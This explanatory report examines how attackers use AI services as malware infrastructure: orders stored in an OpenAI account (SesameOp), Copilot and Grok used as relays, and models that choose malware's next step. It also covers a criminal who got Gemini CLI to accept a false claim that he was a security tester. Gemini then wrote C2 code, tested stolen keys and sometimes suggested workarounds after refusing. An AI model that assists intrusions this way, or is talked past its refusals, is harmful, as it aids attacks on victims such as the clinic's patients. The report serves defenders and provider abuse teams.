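# Provider responsibility when general-purpose AI becomes attacker infrastructure

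## Why attackers run malware through trusted online services

Malware that stays on a computer after a break-in needs a way to receive instructions from the attacker. Security researchers call this channel command and control (C2) and the malware an implant. The servers, domain names and accounts that keep the channel open make up the attacker infrastructure. Attackers can rent this infrastructure or use services from companies that never agreed to supply it, including file storage, sites for sharing snippets of text, messaging apps and, since 2025, services that offer access to AI models. Such a company takes no part in the attack, but it may be able to break the channel by closing an account. What it owes the victims depends a good deal on what it can see and do, which depends on how C2 works.

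### How an implant gets its orders

The implant usually opens the connection, because firewalls commonly block connections from the internet but allow computers inside the network to connect outward. If a command is waiting, the implant fetches it, carries it out and returns the result. It then waits before connecting again.

A North Korean group plants malware called InvisibleFerret on software developers' machines. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a threat-intelligence company's survey of malicious infrastructure, the malware first sends the machine's name, its user and its rough location. It then keeps a separate connection open, through which the operator can run commands on the machine or have it upload files. Other malware needs almost no instructions. An infostealer, a program that gathers passwords and similar data, may collect the data once, send it and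 stop.

InvisibleFerret connects to servers that its operators control. Once researchers know the address of such a server, any network can block traffic to it without losing anything. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists for this purpose, found 14,952 C2 servers between January and June 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous half-year (*Botnet Threat Update*, 2026). This fall does not show that attackers are moving to trusted online services, since the same count had risen by 26% and then 24% in the two preceding half-years. Police can also seize the servers. In May 2024, an international operation called Endgame seized more than 100 servers and blocked over 2,000 domains, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025).

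Some hosting companies ignore or resist complaints about their customers. This business is known as "bulletproof hosting", and the security company Silent Push traces it back to 2006. Domain registrars can be uncooperative too. Infoblox reports that in August 2025 the registrar WebNIC refused to suspend the domain of an active C2 server. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, redirected the domain anyway, so the infected websites contacted researchers instead of the attacker. This gave Infoblox a new view of the infected sites. Taking over a rented server can therefore expose its victims as well as disconnect them from the attacker, but nobody can take over Google Drive in this way.

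### What a trusted service offers the attacker

Suppose the implant reads its orders from a file on Google Drive instead. The victim's network now carries one more encrypted connection to Google, among the many that employees' computers already make. *Web Service* (2020), from MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives this cover as the main attraction: computers on the network were probably contacting the service before the break-in, and the provider's own encryption protects the messages. Blocking the address, which works against a rented server, would cut off everyone who uses Drive for work. Blocklist publishers face the same problem on a larger scale.

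Convenience also matters, perhaps as much as stealth. Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) points out that the attacker doesn't have to set up a server or register a domain, gets the provider's redundant hardware, and can open new accounts with little vetting. Criminals sell many infostealers to buyers with little technical skill, who value easy set-up. But the malware can do only what the service's functions allow, companies that don't need the service can block it without disrupting their work, and some services employ teams that look for this kind of abuse.

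Much of the traffic runs through an API, a service's interface for programs rather than people. To use it, a program often has to present an API key, a secret string that grants access and ties its requests to an account. This is awkward for the attacker, because an implant may have to carry the key, and anyone who captures the malware can then try to extract it. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Yao, Fuller and colleagues, presents a tool that automates this extraction. For instance, malware called LOWBALL downloaded two programs from Dropbox and ran them, and the tool traced both to a single API key. Given that key, Dropbox could look up everything else that had used it.

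### Storing, relaying and pointing elsewhere

Attackers use trusted services in three ways, and a provider sees something different in each.

An attacker and their malware can exchange commands and stolen data through an account on an online service, where one writes and the other reads, so they never connect directly. MITRE ATT&CK lists more than fifty groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that have used web services for two-way communication. RIFLESPINE takes commands from an encrypted file on Google Drive and uploads the results there; OilCheck uses draft messages in a shared Outlook account; CALENDAR uses events in Google Calendar. Other malware reads commands from a public page and may return results by another route or, as MITRE ATT&CK notes, return nothing if the attacker wants no reply. In other cases, the service holds only stolen data. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability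 Trends* (2026) describes attacks that put stolen credentials in newly created GitHub repositories. It also describes a card-skimming campaign that kept its code in customer records at Stripe, the payments company, and sent the stolen card data out through Stripe too.

A service can also relay traffic to a server that the attacker runs. In 2025, a Russian state group that Recorded Future calls BlueAlpha did this with Cloudflare and Microsoft tunnels, which let a server receive traffic through the provider's addresses. Iranian groups did it with Cloudflare Workers, small programs that run on Cloudflare's network. The victim's network records a connection to Cloudflare rather than to the attacker's server. Messaging apps can both relay and store, since they may deliver a message containing an attacker's order immediately and also keep it.

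The remaining use, the dead drop resolver, takes its name from espionage, where a dead drop is a hiding place where one agent leaves something for another. Here the service holds only an address. *Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation* (Fuller, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in malware called Razy. Razy's author encoded the address of a C2 server and posted it on X. On the victim's machine, Razy fetched the post, decoded it and connected to the server. If defenders block that server, the author can post a new address and the implants will find it. X has only a short piece of odd text and a record of who read it, because it hosts none of the later communication.

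Dead drops give a provider unusual leverage, because many copies of the malware may depend on one post. Fuller and colleagues examined 100,000 Windows malware samples from 2012 to 2022 and found 8,906 that used dead drops. Of these, 6,053 relied on just 44 dead drops on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, or about 138 samples per dead drop. A sample is a malicious file, not an infected machine, so the number of victims per post could be much higher or quite small. The leverage also depends on the provider being able to delete the post. Another 2,200 samples took their addresses from blockchain records, which nobody can remove, although websites that display those records can flag them.

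### How common the practice is

The best-known count, now dated, comes from Recorded Future, which examined more than 400 malware families (groups of closely related malware) using data from 2021 and 2022. It found that 25% abused legitimate internet services, and 68.5% of those abused more than one. Infostealers had the highest share at 37%, compared with 17% of mobile malware and 15% of the remote-access tools that give an attacker lasting control of a machine. Of the families that abused such services, 47% used them to send out stolen data, 29% for full two-way C2 and 24% as dead drops, with some overlap. The sample leaned towards malware that the company already tracked and excluded ransomware.

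Counting files instead of families gives a lower figure. Yao and colleagues drew 3,000 malware samples at random, 1,000 for each year from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 86.6% contacted only servers that attackers ran, and 12.2% were classed as contacting only web services, though that second group includes some dead-drop malware, which presumably went on to contact an attacker's server. The second group grew from 53 samples in 2020 to 141 in 2021 and 173 in 2022. On either measure, most malware of the period still used the attacker's own servers.

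It is harder to establish whether the share has risen since. In 2023, Recorded Future expected it to rise but acknowledged that the lack of comparable reporting made a trend difficult to show. Its 2026 reports support that expectation with cases. Recorded Future describes a "continued adversary preference" for trusted platforms and legitimate tools in the first half of 2026, and it found Iranian state groups systematically abusing cloud and consumer services through 2025. These cases are good evidence that the practice persists among capable attackers, but they don't provide a new percentage to compare with the 25%.

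Attackers also spread their infrastructure across providers. Tarahomi's *Double-Edged Sword* compares malicious .com domains from 2021 and 2025 and finds that attackers increasingly used cloud companies for only part of a domain's set-up. The abuse was scattered over many providers, with "no single point of control". The study covers web hosting, name servers and email, not C2 through apps, but the 68.5% figure suggests a similar pattern there.

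### Who can see what

No single party sees a whole attack of this kind.

| | Victim's network | Service provider | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected machine | Yes, if it monitors its computers | Rarely; mostly an internet address that makes requests | A copy of the malware, run in a laboratory |
| Messages | Their timing and size; the content only if it decrypts the traffic | Yes, though the attacker may have encoded or encrypted them | Public posts, and the malware's method of decoding them |
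| Account | No | Login times, addresses, activity | A user name or API key from the malware |
| Other victims | No | Other addresses that contact the same account | Hints, such as public view counts |
| Available action | Block the service, clean the machine | Remove the content, disable the account or key | Report the abuse |

Even when traffic is encrypted, defenders on the victim's network can see some patterns that help reveal command and control (C2). *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (2025) tested a detector that relies partly on such patterns. The detector caught at least one C2 connection for 92% of the malware that was new to it, but caught all of them for only 64%, and legitimate traffic shared some of the same traits. The test covered C2 over web traffic in general, and C2 through trusted services is probably harder to detect. Monitoring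 on the computer itself also shows which program opened the connection. MITRE ATT&CK advises defenders to look for scripts and background processes that contact a well-known service and then upload unusual amounts of data. The service's provider usually can't reliably check which program is connecting.

Providers can see account data that outside researchers cannot. Services such as OneDrive, Dropbox and Discord do not disclose users' login times or internet addresses, so when a tool built by Fuller and colleagues flagged 72 suspected dead drops, the researchers could not determine what the person behind each one intended. They notified the providers and counted the four that stayed online as false alarms. They had no better test, but this one is shaky, since a post may also stay online because the provider's team for handling misuse reports was slow or unconvinced.

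Yet the provider often cannot recognise the abuse without help, because malware has to connect to a service in the same way as every other program, and an encoded server address looks like any other string of characters. The method for decoding the address is in the malware. In the same study, a sample called Mudrop fetched a meaningless-looking string from a WordPress blog. When the researchers applied the sample's decoding method to other WordPress blogs, they found three more dead drops. WordPress could run the same search across its whole platform once someone had given it the method.

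Reports need that kind of detail because a connection alone is weak evidence of abuse. Netskope, a cloud-security company, gave Yao and colleagues 7,000 samples that it suspected of abusing web services, and 32% of them contacted the services only to test the internet connection. The researchers also tried to estimate the number of victims from public counters. Five malicious Pastebin posts had 908,109 views in total, though repeat visits and web crawlers probably inflated that figure. Access logs, if Pastebin keeps them, would allow a much better estimate.

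Recorded Future recommends contacting providers because "they alone have the capability to effectively stop the abuse". This is true of the abused account but not of the whole attack, since the victim can block the service, the malware may have another channel ready, and the implant stays on the machine after the account is closed. Providers are better placed than anyone else to connect one account to others. Yao and colleagues noticed four GitHub repositories, created on the same day under different user names, that all served one malware family, and suspected that weak registration checks had made this easy. GitHub could compare the logins behind the four accounts and close them together, but it would still have trouble telling whether a machine that downloaded from them belonged to a victim or to a researcher running the malware in a laboratory.

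## AI services used to store or relay an attacker's messages

Companies that sell access to AI models may also store customers' conversations and files between visits and fetch web pages for the model to read. An attacker can use this storage to hold messages, or the page fetching to relay them, and neither requires much of the model itself. A stored message stays on the provider's servers until the attacker or the implant (the attacker's malware on the victim's machine) collects it. In a relay, the provider's servers contact the attacker's server and pass its reply to the implant. The clearest example of storage comes from a real intrusion, while the clearest example of relaying comes from a research demonstration.

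### Orders kept in an OpenAI account

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident-response team investigated a break-in at an organisation where intruders had kept access for several months, apparently for espionage. The team found an implant that received its commands from an OpenAI account. Microsoft named the implant SesameOp and published an analysis that November.

The account used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for developers building their own AI helpers. A developer could create an "assistant", a saved record with a name, a description and instructions for a model. OpenAI also stored the developer's messages in threads, and documents in searchable collections called vector stores. The attackers left text in these objects.

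SesameOp carried an API key for the OpenAI account. On a newly infected machine, it listed the account's vector stores and, if none had the machine's name, created one, which in effect registered the victim. It then listed the assistants. Each assistant's description held a label meaning "wait", "order ready" or "result ready", and its instructions pointed to a message. When an order was ready, SesameOp fetched the message, deleted it along with the assistant, then decrypted the order and ran it. It encrypted the output and posted it as a new message, then created another assistant, named after the machine, to signal to the operator that a result was waiting.

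This works the same way as RIFLESPINE's encrypted file on Google Drive, but with more parts. Microsoft describes it as a misuse of built-in capabilities, not a vulnerability or a misconfiguration, so OpenAI had no bug to fix. Its servers stored, listed and deleted objects when someone with a valid key asked, as they would for any customer.

### Why a filter had nothing to judge

AI companies commonly use filters to examine what customers ask a model and what it answers. In the Assistants API, a customer's program could store a message in a thread, and the model would not respond until the program started a "run" on that thread. SesameOp never started a run, so there was no prompt or answer for a filter to examine. Microsoft found that the implant used none of the functions that execute a model, and the company's review with OpenAI confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls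 and had not interacted with any model.

OpenAI could in principle have scanned the stored messages instead, but it would have found encrypted text, which honest customers also have reasons to store. SesameOp contained the private key needed to decrypt its incoming orders, so anyone with a copy of the malware could have read whatever orders remained in the account. Mudrop similarly contained the means of decoding the address it fetched from a WordPress blog, while the provider held the coded text. SesameOp's results were harder to read because the malware encrypted them with a public key, and the attackers probably kept the private key needed to decrypt them.

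OpenAI did have access to the pattern of activity. It is unusual for an account to keep creating and deleting assistants without ever running one, and a monitor that looked at behaviour instead of wording might have noticed. It might also have missed the pattern, because there were few calls and a developer testing a product could look similar.

OpenAI has since acknowledged a related limit in its existing safety systems for customers whose data it doesn't retain. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that these systems judge each interaction separately, although some harmful intentions become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. The company is testing an automated system that looks across related interactions. SesameOp would still be a difficult case if that system examined only exchanges with a model.

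### The takedown and what is not public

Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, and the two companies investigated the misuse together. OpenAI identified an API key and an account that it believed the attacker had used, and disabled both. The decisive lead came from malware that investigators had recovered from the victim's network. Neither company has said that OpenAI had noticed the account before then.

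The companies also haven't said how long the account had been running. Microsoft's post says the intruders had been in the network for "several months", but they may have added the OpenAI channel late. The companies haven't given dates for the report to OpenAI or for the takedown either. OpenAI must have acted between the discovery in July and the publication in early November, so its response could have taken anywhere from a few hours to more than three months. The case is good evidence that a provider can cut off such a channel once someone supplies the key, but it gives very little indication of how quickly.

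It is also unclear whether the attackers opened the account themselves or stole another customer's key. If they stole it, disabling the account would have hurt a second victim. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports that Cisco's threat researchers found malware that can fall back on an OpenAI key already on the infected machine. OpenAI's logs would then show the victim's account, and there would be no attacker's account to ban. OpenAI could still revoke the key, but it would need to tell the customer why.

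Most importantly, the companies haven't said whether any of the infected machines belonged to other organisations, or whether anyone warned the owners, who would still have had to remove the implant. SesameOp labelled objects in the account with the names of infected machines, so the account probably contained at least a partial list of them. OpenAI may also have had the internet addresses the machines connected from.

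Under its current data policy, OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, though it may keep them longer to protect its services or other people. It erases Assistants objects 30 days after a customer deletes them. If similar periods applied in 2025, commands that SesameOp had collected and deleted in the spring were already gone when Microsoft found the implant in July.

### What changed when the Assistants API closed

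OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, but not in response to SesameOp. Microsoft's post had already mentioned the planned retirement, and OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* attributes the change to a simpler design and better performance. The shutdown would have broken any remaining copy of SesameOp that relied on the API, even if its operators had obtained a new key. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, a developer reports that requests for an old assistant now fail, although its vector store is still readable.

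The successor also stores objects called conversations, which replace threads. According to OpenAI, they can hold messages, records of the tools a model has used and other data. The company keeps them until the customer deletes them. A program can still store text without using a model. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* documents a request that saves a conversation with its opening messages and returns a record of it. Prompts, which replace assistants, are more restricted because they can be created only on OpenAI's website, not by a customer's program. OpenAI is phasing out prompts too.

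The retirement removed the objects that SesameOp relied on, but attackers could still use an AI service to store or relay messages. Preventing this entirely would be hard. Applications that let people resume a conversation need somewhere to store it, and OpenAI can't require every stored message to be readable without refusing customers who encrypt their data for good reasons.

### Copilot and Grok as relays

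An attacker who stores messages in an account can lose them all when the provider closes it. In February 2026, the security company Check Point demonstrated a channel that didn't need an account. Its researchers looked for AI assistants that would open a web page chosen by an anonymous visitor, and found that Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok both did (Check Point Research, *AI in the Middle*, 2026).

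The researchers set up a website for a fictional Siamese cat fan club to serve as the attacker's server, and wrote a Windows program to serve as the implant. The program gathered basic information about its machine, opened the assistant's public web page and requested a summary of a page on the cat site. The address of that page included the machine's information, so the site received it when the assistant fetched the page. The page contained a command, which the assistant repeated in its summary and the program then ran. In the test, the command opened the Windows calculator, a common, harmless way to show that an attack works.

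A company watching its own network would have seen a connection to Copilot or Grok but not to the cat site. This concealment is the method's main benefit, but it isn't new. The Hacker News (2026) treats the technique as no different from earlier campaigns that used trusted services for C2. The attacker must already have malware on the machine, and still has to register a domain and run a server, which SesameOp's operators could avoid for this channel.

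Both services would not send data to a bare IP address or an unencrypted site, and some checks were meant to block or clean up requests that plainly carried sensitive information. Check Point Research also expected cruder automated requests to run into rate limits or CAPTCHAs. None of these protections stopped the demonstration. The researchers did not report how long such a channel would keep working in regular use, and a relay that depends on a chatbot repeating a command accurately might be fragile.

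Check Point had not seen attackers use the technique in an active campaign when it published the work, and it described the technique as a potential future method. The company sells a product that inspects traffic to AI services, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger, but Microsoft confirmed the basic finding.

Check Point had informed both companies before publication. Microsoft changed how Copilot fetches web pages but did not specify the change, according to Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), a post on a small technology blog. Microsoft advised organisations to use several layers of defence, since attackers may try to communicate through many kinds of service. The same post reports that, as of 20 February 2026, xAI had not commented publicly on changes to Grok. xAI may have made changes without announcing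 them.

### What a provider can do without an account to ban

Check Point Research recommends that providers require a login, which would probably make it harder for attackers to relay messages through an AI service but would not stop them. With a login, the provider can link requests from the same account and close that account. But attackers can open accounts too, as they apparently did for the four GitHub repositories that Yao and colleagues noticed. A login requirement would also prevent anonymous use by people who have good reasons for it.

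The provider can also block the attacker's server. The relay hides that server from the victim's network, but the provider's own systems have to contact it and therefore have its address. Once the provider knows that a domain belongs to an attacker, it can refuse to fetch pages from it for anyone, which cuts off every implant that uses that domain through the assistant. The attacker can then register another domain, as happens with ordinary blocklists. But the provider can block the attacker's site without blocking Copilot, which the victim's network can't do.

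Providers could also restrict live fetching. OpenAI offers developers a version of its web search that uses only cached pages. An assistant that reads a cached page doesn't contact the attacker's server when the request arrives, so it can't deliver stolen data or collect new commands. It also can't show users the current version of a page. A provider could limit anonymous visitors to cached pages and keep live fetching for people who log in, which would preserve most casual uses of a free assistant.

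Rate limits and checks for automated use would help against an implant that connects every few minutes, but would do less against one that connects once a day. A filter on the AI service's answers might catch a command in plain text, but the attacker controls both the page the service reads and the implant that reads the answer, and can therefore send commands in a code the filter doesn't recognize.

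Some of the defensive work falls to the companies being attacked. Check Point Research wants providers to give companies more control over the outside addresses that AI services open, and companies to stop treating AI traffic as harmless by default. For SesameOp, Microsoft published a search that shows which programs on a company's machines have contacted OpenAI's API, and on how many days. A programming utility that has no reason to use AI would stand out in the results, at least where few other programs contact the API. OpenAI and other providers can't run this search themselves.

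### Whether the AI mattered

SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API much as other malware uses a paste site or a shared folder. An OpenAI spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that "any web service could be abused in this way" (*OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the technical evidence supports the claim. If the attackers had replaced the assistants and threads with records in almost any online database, the implant would have worked the same way.

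The main difference between an AI account and a paste site is privacy. Researchers can read a public Pastebin post, but they need a key to look inside an OpenAI account. An AI provider that stores private data is therefore less likely to receive a useful report from an outsider, and more of the evidence is visible only to the provider. Publicly shared chatbot conversations are closer to posts on a paste site. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* describes attackers who used shared conversations to put dangerous commands in front of people searching the web, whereas SesameOp's messages were meant for an implant.

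In Check Point's demonstration, Copilot and Grok acted as a proxy, a server that fetches pages on someone else's behalf. The model read the page and picked out the command, but a simpler proxy would have achieved the same result by returning the whole page and leaving the implant to find the command. The model's involvement gives the provider one extra chance to intervene, because the model could refuse to repeat a suspicious instruction. However, the provider can't simply switch the function off, since fetching and summarising pages is one of the things people most want from an assistant.

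In both cases, AI services mainly offered attackers a trusted address. Check Point Research observes that companies often allow traffic to AI services by default and rarely treat it as a sensitive route out of the network, which has long been true of file storage. Model safety measures, such as refusals and filters, could do nothing about SesameOp's stored messages and only a little about the relay. Account checks, logs, limits on fetching and an abuse desk that acts on reports would do more, and storage and hosting companies need those too. The model becomes important when the implant sends it a description of the infected machine and asks what to do next. Check Point considers the relay a stepping stone to that use.

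## AI models used to choose malware's next step

SesameOp's operators wrote their own commands, and OpenAI's servers only stored them. In other attacks, an AI model generates the commands. The attacker sets the malware's goal in advance, and once the malware is running on the victim's machine, it queries a model for how to achieve that goal. This involves the provider more deeply in the attack, but it also lets the provider read the requests, because they must reach the model in a form it can interpret.

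### What the provider sees of the loop

The implant sends the model a request, which may describe the infected machine, the goal and the available options. The provider receives this text along with an API key, the time and an IP address. The address belongs to the victim if the implant contacts the provider directly, or to the attacker if the attacker's server relays the request.

Attackers' requests sometimes contain information that helps a provider disrupt their operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes Iranian state hackers who asked Gemini, Google's model, for help with a script that contained the address of their C2 server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Other requests are hard to judge. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a cautious reply, then got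 useful help after claiming to be in a security competition. Google's researchers acknowledge that the same questions would be harmless from a real competitor.

The model then answers, which is the only step that happens on the provider's side. The model can refuse, and the provider can log the exchange or cut off the account before the next request. A refusal won't stop malware whose implant has another source of orders, as some do.

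The provider can't see what the implant does with the model's answer. If the implant reports the result in its next request, the provider learns whether the action worked, and a series of such reports might look like a break-in in progress. If it sends the result to the attacker instead, the provider has only the request and the answer, and can't tell whether any machine ran the command.

### LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX

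In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, investigated emails that impersonated ministry officials and carried malware called LAMEHUG. According to The Hacker News (2025), LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of its tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba coding model, and ran the commands the model returned. Some requests were for commands to collect information about the machine, and others were for commands to gather documents. Alibaba had released the model for others to run. The requests went to Hugging Face, which hosts such models, so Hugging Face was the company in a position to see them.

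Attackers used LAMEHUG against real targets, but nobody has established how well it worked. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* links it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google's researchers, who call it PROMPTSTEAL, say it was the first malware they saw query a language model in a live operation. Cato Networks, a security company, thought the group was testing a new capability on Ukraine rather than mounting a full assault, partly because the code was simple and did little to hide itself.

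MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists LAMEHUG as the first known malware to build AI into its attack. But SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes MalTerminal, a program that asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for remote access, as possibly the earliest example. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed MalTerminal, which may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers.

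The model had a small role in LAMEHUG. The descriptions it turned into commands were fixed in advance, and the results went to the attackers' server, so the model received no information about the machine and couldn't adapt the commands to it. The attackers could presumably have written the commands themselves. Leaving them out of the file gave antivirus software less to recognise, but the file had to contain the descriptions. SentinelLABS found several programs of this type by searching for such text and for API keys.

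Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that reliance on a key is also a weakness, because the malware loses its model when the provider revokes the key. LAMEHUG's operators, however, had about 270 Hugging Face tokens by Cato's count, and these serve the same purpose as API keys. Hugging Face would have had to find and revoke all of them, although requests with the same wording would have helped it link the tokens.

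The malware PROMPTFLUX, which Google's researchers found in June 2025, used a model to rewrite its own code rather than to choose its next step. It was designed to prompt Gemini for new versions that antivirus software wouldn't recognise, and one variant was meant to do so every hour. Google classed it as experimental. Some features were unfinished, the author had switched off the self-updating function in samples Google examined, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

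Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and used what it had learned to improve Gemini's refusals and the classifiers that screen requests. Unlike OpenAI with SesameOp, Google had both a copy of the malware, which included a Gemini API key, and the records in which it could look up that key.

### CLOSEDQUORUM and x47.c

In September 2026, researchers described two pieces of malware that let an AI model choose the next action from a short list. The malware's developer writes the code for each action in advance, and the model names the one to run. This restricts what the malware can do but makes it more reliable, because a program can act on a one-word answer more easily than on code the model writes, which may not work.

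*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows implant that Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, named CLOSEDQUORUM. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The implant can query up to four commercial models in turn, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and run the action with the most votes. DeepSeek's vote decides a tie. The options include stealing data, injecting malicious code into another program and making the implant survive a restart, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026). The models can also choose "move", but the sample had no code to carry it out.

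Once deployed, CLOSEDQUORUM needs no further orders from a person or an attacker-run C2 server. Fetterman calls this "effort displacement", meaning that the attacker hands over a whole phase of the attack, which can then continue while the attacker sleeps. In CLOSEDQUORUM, that phase is narrow. The models choose among a few actions, which a conventional program could also do using fixed rules. Talos doesn't compare the models with such a program, so it's unclear how much better the models would choose.

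Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. The public sample contained placeholder API keys and a dummy webhook (an address to which a program sends messages), so the researchers never saw the system run from start to finish and worked out its decision loop from the code. Development versions show that the developer had a way of adding working keys, and other traces connect the developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards. This is good evidence of a serious criminal project.

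In August 2026, a seller called WraithTools advertised x47.c, a botnet (a system for controlling many infected machines), for between $200 and $950. *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the most expensive package uses xAI's Grok to assess the infected machine and choose among preset ways of staying on it and hiding. Qrator, the security company that documented x47.c, relied on the advertisement, technical documentation, screenshots of the control panel and messages from the seller. These sources show what WraithTools offered, but sellers exaggerate, and Qrator found no test results to support some of the other features.

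If a call to Grok fails, x47.c is supposed to fall back on instructions stored in the malware. xAI could therefore disable the AI feature by revoking a key, but the botnet would keep working. CLOSEDQUORUM depends more on its providers. If none of its four models gives a usable answer, it waits and tries again, so if it lost access to all of them, it would stay on the machine but have no next step to carry out.

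### People who direct an AI agent

In the best-documented case, a person stayed in charge and the AI did most of the work. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, analyses 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets Gemini run commands and edit files. The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026. During that time, he controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and had access to its patient-management database.

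He typed his requests in ordinary Russian. When he asked which machines were online, or what files were on a doctor's computer, Gemini sent the necessary commands to his C2 server and gave him the results. He wrote 11% of the text in the logs. Gemini wrote all the code and, by Trend Micro's estimate, diagnosed 90% of the faults.

The "six minutes" is how long it took to get a new command-and-control (C2) server running after the attacker told Gemini to follow a migration guide it had helped him write. The botnet took longer to recover. When he came back from a break, no infected machine had connected, and the last one returned two hours and 40 minutes after his instruction. That is still a quick recovery for one person who left the debugging to Gemini. Trend Micro observes that removing a server still works but achieves less when an attacker can replace it so easily.

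Gemini's safeguards worked only some of the time. The man had got Gemini to accept his claim that he was an authorised security tester, and the tool carried that claim into each new session. Gemini still refused to build a self-spreading program that would infect as many machines as possible. When he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to another task. Sometimes, though, Gemini declined a request and then suggested how he could do the work himself.

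The clinic's computers contacted only the criminal's own C2 system, not Gemini, so the clinic's network showed no sign that AI was involved. But Google handled the man's stated intentions, the commands for each machine and the results over many sessions, which was far more incriminating than what Hugging Face handled with LAMEHUG. A case like this gives a provider its best chance of recognising an attack. Trend Micro learned of the operation because the man had accidentally left his working files exposed online.

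Attackers have also begun to put agents closer to the victims. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent that helps carry out orders its operators send through the messaging app Telegram. The botnet breaks into exposed servers that run Docker, a system for packaging software, and spreads to other machines it can reach.

In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. Attackers' overall use of AI is growing quickly. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had already described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use. But publicly documented cases in which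 a model directs malware on a victim's machine are still few, and some of those are prototypes or advertisements.

### Whose account the requests come from

Every request to a commercial model uses someone's access. The effect of a ban depends on whose it is.

| Source of access | What the provider's records show | Who is affected if the provider cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own account | The details given at registration, perhaps only an email address | The attacker, until they open another |
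| Reseller's account | The reseller, with several customers' requests possibly mixed together | The attacker and the reseller's other customers |
| Key stolen from a third party | A genuine customer, perhaps with unfamiliar requests or addresses | The customer, until it replaces the key |
| Key found on the infected machine | A genuine customer, at its usual internet address | The victim of the attack |
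| Model run without a provider | Nothing | Nobody |

An attacker's own account can be cheap and nearly anonymous. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) surveys services that offer free access to anyone with a disposable email address, and a few that don't require an account. Free use is limited, but an attacker can get around the limits by opening more accounts.

Resellers can hide the customer behind a legitimate-looking account. Fishbein describes middlemen who take cryptocurrency without checking identity and fund an account with a leading AI company on the buyer's behalf. The AI company can close the account if it detects abuse, but it has no useful identity to pursue, and the buyer can get another account cheaply. Other resellers sell a finished product. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that Kriminal, marketed as an AI model for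 criminals, was Grok. If xAI recognised an account behind such a service, closing it could cut off many criminals at once.

Thieves also take access from paying customers. According to Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, the criminal in the Gemini CLI case rotated through 73 probably stolen Gemini keys, which kept his costs near zero. In one session he gave Gemini 40 keys, which probably belonged to other Google customers, and it tested each one and wrote a program to switch between them.

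A single break-in can give attackers keys to several AI providers' services. Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on a company's AI gateway, software that passes requests from employees or applications to different models. The attackers searched the gateway for the providers' keys, passwords and other secrets. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) also reports that attackers are stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing.

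Keys left in published software appear to be much less useful. Fishbein found 647 in files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, but about 99.5% no longer worked. She suspects that AI providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them. Many of the files were old, though, so some keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners.

Stolen access is often difficult to tell from an attacker's own. Google's researchers think LAMEHUG probably used stolen tokens. Fishbein considers free Hugging Face accounts a better explanation and cites an analysis that found no credentials in the malware. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 270 tokens Cato reported, unless the two companies examined different versions. If the tokens were stolen, revoking them would have interrupted service for up to 270 customers. If they came from the attackers' own free accounts,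 Hugging Face could have revoked them without affecting anyone else, but the attackers could have replaced them for free.

Talos reports finding NIK C2, malware that can fall back on a victim's OpenAI key, and an active server in the wild (Raghuprasad, 2026). It has moderate confidence that the system is fully functional. The model doesn't choose the malware's next step. A human operator writes a request, for example to analyse stolen data, and the implant sends it to OpenAI from the infected machine and returns the answer.

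Because the request leaves from the victim's machine, OpenAI sees the victim's internet address even when the operator supplies the key. If the malware also uses the victim's key, only the wording of the requests could reveal the theft, particularly if the customer normally uses the key for something else. OpenAI would then have to distinguish a compromised customer from a malicious one. Revoking the stolen key would do less damage than banning the whole account, which could shut down the victim's own products.

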